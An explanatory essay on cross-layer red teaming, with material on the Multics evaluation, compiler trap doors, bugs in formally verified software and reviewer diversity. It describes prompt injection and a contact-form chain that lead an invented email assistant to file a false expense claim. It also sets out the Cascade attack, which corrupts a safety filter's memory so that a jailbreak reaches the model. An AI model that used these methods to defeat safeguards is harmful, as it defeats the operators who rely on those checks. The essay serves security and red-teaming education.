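# Cross-layer red teaming: attacking a proposed design from a level its designers did not work on

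## What is a cross-layer attack on a design?

In cross-layer red teaming, one party claims that a design is safe or secure, and another tries to break it from a level of the system the designers did not work on, such as the computers underneath, the software around the part they improved, or the routines of the people who use it. The practice is old but has no settled name. In 1974 the US Air Force evaluated the Multics operating system for weaknesses in hardware, software and procedures, and in 2025 testers of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on the AI model inside it.

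### Who attacks, and under what rules

A red team is a group that attacks a system or a plan on its owner's behalf, so that the owner can fix what the group finds. The *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes showing the defenders which of their measures work. The colour comes from a table-top war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). Cold War simulations made the term popular in the United States, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Computer security specialists then adopted the term, and AI developers took it from them.

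The proposer puts forward a design and makes a claim for it, and the attacker tries to show that the claim is false. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes a long-running military example. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a programme to look for weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit in American ballistic-missile submarines. The Navy was in effect the proposer, claiming that the submarines could survive. The attackers had access to the details of the submarine programme and answered to a senior official outside its management who could order corrections. They had more freedom than most red teams because they did not have to imitate Soviet habits of thought and could pursue any method of attack that physics and engineering allowed.

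Attackers still need some limits, because an attacker with unlimited access can always win. A threat model sets these limits by stating who the attacker is, what the attacker can reach and know, and what counts as success. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that combine software, hardware and AI weaknesses, uses three kinds of attacker. A remote attacker can send queries and files but can't see inside the system. A privileged attacker controls part of the system, such as the database from which the model draws its facts. A hardware attacker can measure or disturb the machines themselves. An attacker can also gain more access during an attack, for example when a remote attacker finds a software flaw that gives administrator rights.

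### The layers of a deployed AI system

A layer is a level at which someone can describe and change a system. A data centre's memory chips are in one layer, and a finance department's rule about receipts is in another. Banerjee and colleagues divide an AI system into hardware, software and application layers. Their application layer includes the models, the databases and the agents (AI models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account). A finer division is more useful for finding blind spots, because different teams often train a model, write its filters and build its tools. The division should also include people and procedures. NIST's definition of *vulnerability* covers weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the information system itself.

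From the bottom up, the layers look roughly like this:

| Layer | What a designer there usually optimises | What that designer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware: processors, memory, connections | Speed, cost, reliability | Programs that share a machine cannot disturb one another's memory |
| Software libraries: operating system, database, code that opens files | Features, speed, compatibility | The hardware returns exactly what a program stored |
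| Model | Useful answers, and refusal of harmful requests | Danger shows in the text that the model receives |
| Safeguards: filters on what goes in and comes out | Catching harmful text with few false alarms | Every request passes the filter, and the filter and the model read the same text |
| Application and tools: mailbox, forms, permissions | Finishing tasks with few interruptions | The model and the filters have already stopped the bad requests |
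| People and procedures | Quick and consistent handling of cases | The system's records mean what they appear to mean |

Most of the assumptions in the right-hand column concern another layer, and the people who rely on them can seldom test them. None of these assumptions is careless, since a team that writes filters cannot also check whether memory chips work.

### An invented example: the office assistant

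Suppose a company gives its staff a language-model assistant that reads incoming email and can file expense claims. Its designers reasonably worry about emails that try to give it orders, so they have trained the model to refuse suspicious instructions. They claim that no outsider can get money out of the company by sending an email.

An attack at the designers' own layer might be a newsletter with a hidden line telling the assistant to file a claim payable to the sender. This is prompt injection, which *AVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating the security of AI systems, defines as embedding malicious instructions in an input to hijack the model's behaviour. When the instructions take over an agent, as they would here, the attack is usually called agent hijacking. The designers have collected many such emails, and the model refuses nearly all of them. When one gets through, they add it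 to the training data and retrain the model.

An attack from another level could start with the contact form on the company's website, which sends whatever a visitor types to staff from an internal address. The assistant's application code labels all mail from internal addresses as mail from a colleague. The finance department pays claims under £200 without checking them if the assistant filed them, because it assumes that only staff can ask the assistant for anything. An outsider uses the form to request a £140 refund for the train fare of last week's guest speaker, and includes a receipt and bank details. The assistant files the claim and the company pays.

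No sentence in that message is suspicious, and a conscientious secretary who believed it came from a colleague would also have filed the claim. More training of the same kind would help only if it went so far that the model also refused the honest requests the company bought it to handle. The problem began with the designers' threat model, which assumed that an attacker writes malicious instructions and succeeds if the model obeys them. The train fare does not count as an attack under that definition. A better threat model would describe an outsider who can use anything open to the public, knows how the company handles expenses, and succeeds if the company pays a false claim.

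A cross-layer attack enters at a layer other than the one the proposer optimised, or combines weaknesses from such layers. The train fare attack does both, but a single weakness can be enough. For example, if the expenses tool accepted claims from anyone who found its web address, the outsider could submit one directly, without using the assistant.

### Joining weaknesses

An exploit chain is a series of weaknesses used in sequence, where each makes the next one usable. In the train fare attack, the contact form supplies the internal address, the address leads to the label "colleague", the assistant files the claim because of that label, and the finance department skips its check because the assistant filed the claim.

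Suppose the company decides to spend more on testing. It could test the same layer with ten thousand hidden instructions instead of a hundred. That would probably find some new wordings that fool the model, but it would reveal nothing about the contact form. Or the company could send a separate specialist to each layer. The web specialist notices that the form produces internal addresses and rates this a minor nuisance, since an email cannot move money. The auditor notices the missing check on small claims and accepts it, since only staff can file them. The model specialist reports a high refusal rate. Each specialist has described one layer accurately, but the outsider still gets the £140. To find the chain, someone has to consider the weaknesses together and ask whether the form's internal addresses undermine the auditor's assumption that only staff can file claims.

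Separate reviews are still useful. They would catch an expenses tool that was open to the whole web. They would also stop the train fare if any one specialist insisted on a repair for its own sake, because a chain fails when any link does. The joined attack matters most where every weakness looks too small to be worth fixing. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that secure components can form a vulnerable system because of how they interact. They add the less often quoted converse that insecure components can form a secure system if they have the right controls around them.

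*Cascade*, by Banerjee and colleagues, contains a worked example of a chained attack on an AI service. One component of the service rewrites the user's request, which tends to spoil the exact wording on which many attacks depend. A filter judges whether the request is harmful, and another model answers it. An attacker who can only write prompts needs a single prompt that gets past all three. An attacker who can also exploit a software flaw can crash the rewriting component, and because builders often treat that component as optional, requests then skip it. The filter and the answering model hold separate copies of the request in memory, so the attacker can corrupt the filter's copy without changing the model's. The filter then passes a request it would otherwise have blocked, and the answering model receives the original. The attacker then needs only an ordinary jailbreak, an input that makes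 a model give output its developer trained it to refuse.

Banerjee and colleagues calculated a success rate of between 57 and 77 per cent, depending on how the attacker corrupts the filter's memory. They multiplied their own rates for evading the filter and for jailbreaking the model by memory-fault rates from earlier research, as if the steps were independent, and left out the crash of the rewriting component. The attacker must also be able to run programs on the same physical machines as the target. The numbers are therefore better evidence that the steps can be combined than of how often the whole attack would work against a live service.

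### How the practice differs from its neighbours

In an ordinary design review, reviewers check whether a design meets its requirements, and they usually accept the designers' view of where the design ends. A cross-layer attacker starts from an outcome that the proposer has ruled out, such as a payment to an outsider, and works backwards through whatever could cause it. Both can happen on paper before anyone builds anything. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to begin when a project is first conceived, by asking whether it needs AI at all. They also object to treating red teaming as a hunt for clever ways to break things, because the purpose is to improve the product. The Defense Science Board took the same view of military red teaming, which is supposed to benefit both sides.

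Cross-layer red teaming is harder to distinguish from penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system under agreed constraints. According to one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most penetration tests also look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would. The two differ mainly in scope. NIST's catalogue of security controls describes penetration testers as experts in network, operating system or application security, and treats red team exercises as an extension of their work to business processes and to deceiving staff by email, by telephone or in conversation. A penetration test that covered everything from the memory chips to the finance department would therefore be a cross-layer exercise, even if it wasn't called one.

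Many people now use "AI red teaming" to mean jailbreaking, which is much narrower. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave, and CSET observed that this was closer to stress-testing software than to what security red teams do. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) also found that prompting a finished system was the dominant method for generative AI. The US executive order of October 2023, which the paper quotes, defined red teaming more broadly. It referred to flaws and vulnerabilities in "an AI system", which could include the contact form as well as the model.

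A literature review that Sinha and colleagues drew on shows how separate the two kinds of testing had become. It covered 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on computer security red teams. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning for ordinary software flaws or exploiting them. No security paper reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, and CSET noted that Google and NVIDIA had already described wider programmes. Still, a typical team from either group would not have examined both the office assistant's model and the form.

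### Defence in depth

The standard answer to the fact that any single protection may fail is defence in depth: several different protections, placed so that an attack which gets past one meets another. A definition in NIST's *defense-in-depth* entry stresses that the protections should be of different kinds, so that one catches what another misses, and other definitions there extend the idea from technology to people and operations. (Security writers often call these protections "layers" as well. "Barriers" avoids the confusion, since two barriers can sit in the same layer of a system.)

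The case for it is strong for AI systems because many model weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues cite adversarial images, pictures altered so that a classifier mislabels them, which researchers have studied for more than a decade without making classifiers much more robust. They recommend designs that do not rely on the model being perfectly secure and that add protections around it to make attacks harder.

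A second barrier adds less protection when it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose the company puts a filter in front of the assistant's mailbox. If the filter and the model each miss one malicious email in ten, and their misses are independent, then one in a hundred gets past both. But the email about the guest speaker's train fare gets past both every time, because the filter and the model both judge messages by their wording, and this one's wording is innocent. Requiring somebody to telephone the colleague who supposedly sent the request would catch it, because that check doesn't depend on the wording.

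## Why does a design fail at a layer its designer did not work on?

A claim that a design is safe has the form "if assumptions A hold, then property P holds," even when nobody has written the assumptions down. For the office assistant, P was that no outsider can get money out of the company by sending an email, and A included the assumption that mail labelled as a colleague's comes from a colleague. The designers tested P by sending the model hostile emails, but they attached the correct labels themselves, so the assumption was true in every test.

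Suppose the designers' reasoning from A to P contains no mistake. Then P can fail only if some part of A is false, so an attacker who wants P to fail has to look for a false assumption. Real reasoning does contain mistakes, which means both sources of failure count, and a simple bound adds them up:

Pr(P fails) ≤ Pr(P fails while A holds) + Pr(A is false)

Suppose a design has a 4 per cent chance of failing because of a fault in the layer its designers worked on, and rests on five assumptions about other layers, each with a 2 per cent chance of being false. Its total chance of failure is then at most 14 per cent. If the designers halve the chance of a fault in their own layer, that limit drops to 12 per cent, and if they remove every such fault, it is still 10 per cent. Someone who instead makes sure that one of the assumptions is true also lowers the limit from 14 to 12 per cent.

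The sum is only an upper limit, because a false assumption can be harmless. For example, a wrong label does no damage if the finance department phones the supposed sender anyway. The percentages also reflect the designers' uncertainty, not how often an attack would succeed, since an attacker who finds a harmful false assumption can usually exploit it every time.

Assumptions can also stop being true. The people who maintain one layer often don't know that another layer depends on some detail of it, and they change the detail for good reasons. This happened at least twice in Multics, the operating system that the US Air Force evaluated in the early 1970s.

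### The Air Force's attack on Multics

Multics let many people use one large computer at once, and its designers had made security a main goal from the start. The Air Force wanted it for a data centre in the Pentagon, where people with different security clearances would share a machine. The alternative was a separate computer for each level of secrecy, which an Air Force panel had estimated would cost up to $100 million a year extra. Karger and Schell recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Honeywell, which sold Multics, at first declined to work on better security because it considered the system secure enough. The Air Force ordered the evaluation to gather evidence that Honeywell was wrong.

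Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation*, describe the work, which ran from March 1972 to June 1973. They could spend less than half of one person's time on it, so they aimed to find only one vulnerability in each of three areas: hardware, software and procedures. For each area they hypothesized a weakness, confirmed that the real system had it, and practised the attack on an Air Force copy of Multics in Rome, New York. They then used it on the system at MIT while trying to keep the staff from noticing. They succeeded in all three areas.

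Karger and Schell had both worked on Multics as students at MIT, and some people later claimed that they had succeeded only because of special access. The two denied it. They had left the development team months before anyone considered an evaluation, they used no privileged accounts on the systems they attacked, and any user of the MIT machine could read the source code. But they knew the system unusually well, so the small effort they needed is a poor guide to how much a stranger would have needed.

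A broken hardware access check is easy to overlook, because programs that make only permitted requests still run correctly. Karger and Schell wrote a background program, the subverter, that regularly attempted operations the processor should block. In 1,100 hours, it detected no component failures that affected security. While experimenting with it, however, they found an arrangement of instructions that made a properly working processor skip the access check, so a user could read or change data without permission. Engineers had introduced the flaw in a field modification, a change to machines already in use, so no test of the original circuits could have found it.

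The software flaw is the better example. Multics arranged programs in eight rings of privilege, with the core of the operating system in ring 0 and ordinary users' programs further out. Its processor, the Honeywell 645, had no circuits for rings, so software had to imitate them, which made every crossing between rings slow. The processor also had a "master mode", in which it ignored access permissions. By convention, the designers kept all master-mode code in ring 0.

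One master-mode routine, the signaller, reported faults to the user's program. Every fault meant a slow trip into ring 0 and out again, so the designers moved the signaller into the user's ring to save time. They thought this was safe because a user's program could enter master-mode code only at its first word, where a short piece of protective code checked the call. But programmers had written that protective code for ring 0, where the caller was another part of the operating system and a bad call could only be an accident. If the call was invalid, the code passed control to an error routine, which it found by following a pointer that the caller had supplied and nobody had checked. The pointer was good in ring 0, but in the user's ring a malicious caller could use it to choose where the processor went next while the processor was still ignoring permissions.

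Karger and Schell traced the flaw to two seemingly independent facts, the unchecked pointer and the possibility of landing in other master-mode code. They thought that because the two were separate, anyone building the system was unlikely to recognise the problem. A reviewer of the protective code would have found it adequate for ring 0, while a reviewer of the move would have seen a routine with one guarded entrance. Karger and Schell's first attempt to use the flaw crashed the MIT machine because they were working from an out-of-date listing, and the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

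The lasting repair was made in another layer, the hardware. Honeywell's next processor, the 6180, had circuits for the rings, so master-mode code no longer had a reason to run in the user's ring. *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, by Van Vleck, one of the system's designers, reports that the new hardware also checked the arguments that programs passed to inner rings. Van Vleck had learned of the break-in when the attackers handed him his own password. They had entered through an obsolete part of the operating system, left over from a student's thesis, that handled its arguments wrongly.

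His account of the password file shows how one layer can come to depend on a bug in another. Van Vleck's code scrambled each password before storing it, by squaring it and discarding some of the digits. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, had a bug that made the squares of large numbers wrong. The attackers had to build special tables to allow for the faulty arithmetic, which made their work somewhat harder. If someone had fixed the compiler without changing the password code, nobody could have logged in.

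**Procedures.** Karger and Schell also looked at how Honeywell produced and distributed its software. They planted a trap door, a hidden way past the access controls, in the copy of Multics at MIT that Honeywell used to develop the 6180 version. The trap door was harmless, though changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon. Their 1974 report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year later, when the altered routine returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. (Van Vleck writes that nobody ever discovered a back door in a 6180 Multics, but Karger and Schell's account is more detailed and cites a page on his website for the discovery.) The attack needed no flaw in Multics beyond the trap door itself. It worked because customers assumed that the program they received was the one Honeywell's developers had meant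 to send.

### The compiler trap door

Karger and Schell had planted their trap doors in object code, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code people write and read. An obvious defence is to discard the object code, inspect the source and recompile it. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the source code so the Air Force could do this.

The defence assumes that the compiler translates source code faithfully, so that clean source produces a clean program. Inspecting the source does not test that assumption. The 1974 report pointed out that an attacker could put the trap door in the compiler, which would then add it to the operating system whenever somebody compiled the relevant part. This trap door survives recompilation of the whole system. A suspicious customer might recompile the compiler as well, but would be using the corrupted compiler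 to do it. If that compiler also detects when it is compiling a new copy of itself, it can insert the same trap door into the copy. Anyone who reads the source code of the operating system and the compiler will then find nothing wrong in either.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of UNIX, built such a trap door into an early version of it. He described it in his 1984 Turing Award lecture and credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document", which was the Multics report. He corrected the reference after Karger and Schell gave him a new copy.

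Inspecting the source code more carefully cannot help here, because the fault isn't in the source code. The US government's strictest security rating, drawn up in the 1980s, addressed this by requiring developers to generate new versions with a compiler they kept under strict control. Van Vleck thought the Air Force would have needed to write its own compiler from scratch. Either way, the customer still relies on something else, such as the people who control the compiler or the older tools used to build the new one.

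### Where the faults lie in software with a proof

Formal verification provides an unusually clear test of this analysis. Developers state the desired property mathematically, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program has it. If a fault is later found, one can ask whether it lay in the part with the proof or in something the proof depends on. This is harder with ordinary software, where it can be unclear which layer a fault belongs to or what the designers assumed.

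Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing C compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random programs that each had exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. A compiler whose result differed from the majority was probably at fault. They reported more than 325 bugs to the makers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another.

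One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which had no proof at the time. Two more bugs came from the developers' mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out a limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number too large to fit. The proof was sound for the processor as described, so it did not rule out this error. The assembler, a separate program, caught it.

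The researchers found no wrong code from CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. This result matters because they had built Csmith mainly to attack those stages. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used compiler without a proof, 49 were in the middle stages. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. After about six years of computing time, Csmith could not make the new version produce wrong code.

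In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, writing tests, and building a tool that disturbs the network and the disk in ways the operating system permits, such as delivering a message twice.

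| Where the bug lay | Bugs | What the developers took for granted | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shim layer": code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Messages arrive once and complete, the disk finishes every write, memory suffices | Servers crashed or hung in nine cases; some bugs lost or corrupted data |
| Specification: the written statement of the property | 2 | The written property is the one users need | A server with its protection against repeated requests switched off still passed |
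| Verification tools | 3 | A report of success means that the proof checker finished its work | After the checker crashed, a false program could pass |

Chapar has the clearest mismatch. Its algorithm needs a reliable network, but the connecting code sent updates by UDP, a fast, standard method that may lose messages or deliver them twice. Chapar is meant to guarantee that a reader who can see an effect can also see its cause, so that nobody sees a reply without the message it answers, for example. When an old update arrived a second time, a server applied it again over a newer one, and a reader could then see the reply but not the message. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their proof requires, but users with an ordinary network did not get the guarantee.

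Two of the tool bugs combined like an exploit chain. The IronFleet download included incompatible library files that made its proof checker crash on startup. On its own, a user would have noticed and fixed this, but the program that ran the checker misinterpreted the resulting message and reported success. A developer could therefore get a finished program and a clean result for code that nobody had verified.

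The location of a bug can also be misleading about which layer is at fault. One of Verdi's crashes happened inside a function that the tools had generated from proved code. The function behaved as proved, but it used more memory the further a server fell behind, and it ran out when the server had more than 500,000 requests to catch up on. The proof did not cover memory use, and Fonseca and colleagues counted the bug under the shim layer.

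In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another, which were the main thing the developers had proved correct. That count alone is weak evidence that the proofs helped, because protocol bugs were also rare in systems without proofs. Of 555 reported bugs the researchers sampled from four such systems, all mature, only 12 were in protocols. At that rate, 16 bugs picked at random would include no protocol bug about 70 per cent of the time. But most of the 555 were in storage and management features that the prototypes lacked or kept very simple. The same 12 make up about a fifth of the 58 bugs in communication, recovery, logging and protocols, which are closer to what the prototypes contained. At that higher rate, 11 bugs picked at random would include no protocol bug only about 8 per cent of the time.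 Since the researchers were also looking for protocol bugs in particular, the proofs probably did help.

The study is less informative about the layers further down, because Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof checker. They concluded that faults cluster where proved and unproved code meet, and not in the rest of the system, but they were unlikely to find many faults in the layers they had excluded.

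Later work has found such faults. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The blogger set an AI agent to attack the program, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be proved. In about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code. It found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proof, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program relies. The runtime error was in a layer below anything lean-zip's developers had worked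 on, and it affected other Lean programs too.

The core of the checker can fail as well. In July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid, accepted it because of a bug, and so did a separately written checker, according to a notice on the security site Openwall (2026). Another user exposed the trick three days later. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that made Lean show a bogus proof as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed it. These bugs don't make genuine proofs wrong. They matter most when an attacker supplies the proof, but the usual threat model is an honest mathematician or programmer who wants to catch mistakes.

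Faults can also lie inside the proved part of a design. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries made by the company Cryspen. Nine were in code without a proof, including one that caused actual decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. In one, the developers specified a multiplication wrongly and then used the specification as an axiom, a statement that other proofs may use without proving it, so this case still fits the pattern of a false assumption. Another was a false proof about how the library encodes data, which looks like a failure in the designers' own layer.

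Cryspen disputed the earlier findings. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's own firm, Symbolic Software, refers to Cryspen as CE Labs and quotes its reply that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Cryspen gave that reply in February 2026, when Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities. Later revisions of Kobeissi's paper raised the count to 13, so the reply doesn't settle the status of the four. Cryspen can also point to a good record. Its *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) mentions only "several bugs" in nine years of use of HACL*, another library, which has 245,000 lines of verified code.

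### Were these people just careless?

A sceptic could say that layers are irrelevant, because mistakes survive wherever people are careless. Karger and Schell attributed the hardware flaw in Multics to carelessness. A hardware engineer who had repeated the access tests after the field modification might well have caught it without knowing anything about the operating system. Some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were just as ordinary. Verdi, for example, destroyed its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Any programmer who writes file-handling code would call that a mistake, regardless of what the proof required.

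The sceptic is right that a competent person looking at the neglected layer can find faults like these without thinking about several layers at once. But nobody looks there if the review stays in the proposer's layer. Carelessness can explain how a fault gets into a system, but whether it stays there depends on where people check. The people who built CompCert and Verdi were careful enough to write machine-checked proofs, and most of their remaining mistakes were still in the parts they had not proved.

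The signaller's failure is harder to blame on carelessness. The protective code was adequate for the place it was written for, and moving a slow routine closer to its users was sensible engineering. The designers even had a reason to think the move was safe. In Chapar, the algorithm was correct and UDP is a normal way to send messages. The fault lay in the combination, so even a stricter reviewer who saw only one half could reasonably have approved it.

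It is hard to tell from these cases how common each kind is. Karger and Schell sought only one vulnerability per area, so their finding some in all three says little about the proportions. Among the 11 shim-layer bugs, several look like ordinary programming mistakes and at least two, both in Chapar, depend on what the algorithm needed from the network, but classifying them is a matter of judgement. The distinction still affects whom to ask for help. A file-handling specialist could have found Verdi's backup bug in an afternoon, but finding the signaller flaw required knowing both what the protective code trusted and who could call it after the move.

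## When do two different reviewers find more than one reviewer working twice?

Suppose a company can pay for two reviews of a design before launch. It could hire two specialists in the same layer, or one in each of two layers. The mixed pair can find more faults or fewer, depending on which faults each specialist tends to miss. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues worked out the mathematics in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000).

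### The miss-probability model

The model starts from a list of all the faults a design might contain. For each fault i, the miss probability a(i) is the chance that one application of method A fails to find it, and b(i) is the same for method B. A method can be a kind of test, or a specialist with certain training and a certain amount of time. Averaging a(i) over all the faults, with likelier faults weighted more heavily, gives the chance that A misses a fault picked at random.

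Now suppose two people apply method A separately. Each misses fault i with probability a(i), so both miss it with probability a(i)². Averaging over the faults gives

share missed by A twice = average of a² = (average of a)² + variance of a

The last step rearranges the definition of variance. Variance is never negative, so applying A twice misses at least the square of A's average miss rate. It misses exactly that much only if every fault is equally hard for A. Otherwise, one person missing a fault suggests that it is hard to find with this method, so the next person who uses the method will probably miss it too.

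If one person applies A and another applies B, both miss fault i with probability a(i) × b(i), and the average is

share missed by A and B = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the chance that A and B both miss a fault is lower than the product of their average miss rates, which can never happen when the same method is applied twice.

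Suppose half of a system's faults are in its AI model and half are in the software around it. A model specialist misses 20 per cent of the model faults and 90 per cent of the software faults, and a software specialist does the reverse, so each alone misses 55 per cent overall. Two model specialists together miss 4 per cent of the model faults and 81 per cent of the software faults, or 42.5 per cent overall. One specialist of each kind together miss 18 per cent (0.2 × 0.9) of each kind of fault. Someone who assumed that the reviewers' overall misses were independent would expect either pair to miss about 30 per cent (0.55 × 0.55). It would take ten model specialists to get below 18 per cent, and almost all the faults they missed would be in the software.

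With these miss rates, two model specialists do better than the mixed pair once more than about 82 per cent of the faults are in the model. If 90 per cent are, the two specialists miss 11.7 per cent of all faults, while the mixed pair still misses 18 per cent. Littlewood and colleagues proved that using review methods A and B once each is better than using either twice, provided that two uses of A would do exactly as well as two of B. By the same inequality, even without that condition, a mixed pair is never worse than the worse of the two matched pairs.

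### Faults that exist only in combination

Every fault described so far belongs to one layer, and someone who knows that layer has a good chance of finding it. The train fare attack on the office assistant was different, because neither the web specialist nor the auditor reported anything serious.

Suppose a fifth of all faults exist only as combinations that neither specialist can see alone, and the rest are split equally between model and software as before. The mixed pair misses 18 per cent of the ordinary faults and all of the combinations, or 34.4 per cent of all faults (0.8 × 18 + 20). That is almost twice the earlier figure, and combinations make up more than half of it. Hiring more specialists of either kind reduces the share of ordinary faults missed, but the total can't fall below 20 per cent.

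Suppose the company can afford one more review. It could hire another software specialist, who would miss 64 per cent of all faults working alone. Or it could hire someone who looks only for ways to combine weaknesses across layers, and who finds half of those combinations and nothing else. This second reviewer would miss 90 per cent of all faults working alone and rank last among individual reviewers, but would be the more useful addition. Hiring them lowers the share of faults missed from 34.4 to 24.4 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent for the software specialist.

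The figure of one fifth is invented, and the assumption that separate specialists never stop a combination is pessimistic, since repairing one link is enough to stop it. If each specialist has a one-in-ten chance of insisting on such a repair in a given combination, the mixed pair misses 30.6 per cent instead of 34.4. Separate reviews then help somewhat against combinations, but much less than against ordinary faults.

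### Checkers and testers of railway software

Littlewood and colleagues applied their model to an earlier laboratory experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained half of 88 computer science students to check programs by reading the code, and the other half to test programs by running them. After some exclusions, they had results from 27 checkers and 36 testers. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight faults copied from real ones found at signalling contractors.

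Some faults were easy for one group to find and very hard for the other. In one case, 15 per cent of the checkers missed the fault, compared with 94 per cent of the testers. For another fault, the rates were 78 per cent for checkers and 19 per cent for testers. Nobody worked in pairs, so the shares below are calculated from the miss rates for each fault.

| Faults missed by | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
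|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

Testers missed 48 per cent of the faults on average and checkers missed 43 per cent, but a checker still found more faults when paired with a tester than with another checker. This was true even in program 1, where the faults that were hard for checkers were slightly harder than average for testers too. A mixed pair can find more faults even when the covariance is positive, as long as it is small compared with the variance it replaces.

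The mix of faults also matters. Four of the sixteen faults were in how a program labels sections of a train's route. Checkers missed 70 per cent of these and testers 29 per cent, but testers did worse than checkers on the other twelve. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that if half the faults in a new program were of the route kind, two testers would miss slightly fewer than a mixed pair, 19.2 per cent against 19.4 per cent. But that calculation treats all faults of one kind as equally hard, so it leaves out much of the variation in difficulty that makes repeating a review less useful. Calculating from the sixteen individual faults, with the same half-and-half weighting, gives 23.4 per cent for two testers and 19.5 per cent for the mixed pair. Estimating miss rates by layer, as in the example of the model and software specialists, also makes a second review of the same kind look better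 than it is.

The experiment used sixteen faults and a group of students, so it can't establish how large the benefit is elsewhere. It does show the benefit with real people, using methods whose difference could be expected to matter, since testers see a program's behavior, while checkers see how it produces that behavior.

### People who work apart make the same mistakes

Two reviewers may not be independent even if they never talk to each other. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In multi-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's result. Its supporters expected the versions to fail independently, so that a majority would almost never be wrong.

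Knight and Leveson published an experiment in 1986 in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs.

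At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The mistakes the students shared were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when their angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked for only one. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the mistakes, because in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of them.

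Supporters of the method objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cited a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a process close to the one the critics recommended and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They added that many of the programs that failed together had seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the code. Certain inputs were hard to handle, and programmers made different mistakes on them.

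Voting among the versions still helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

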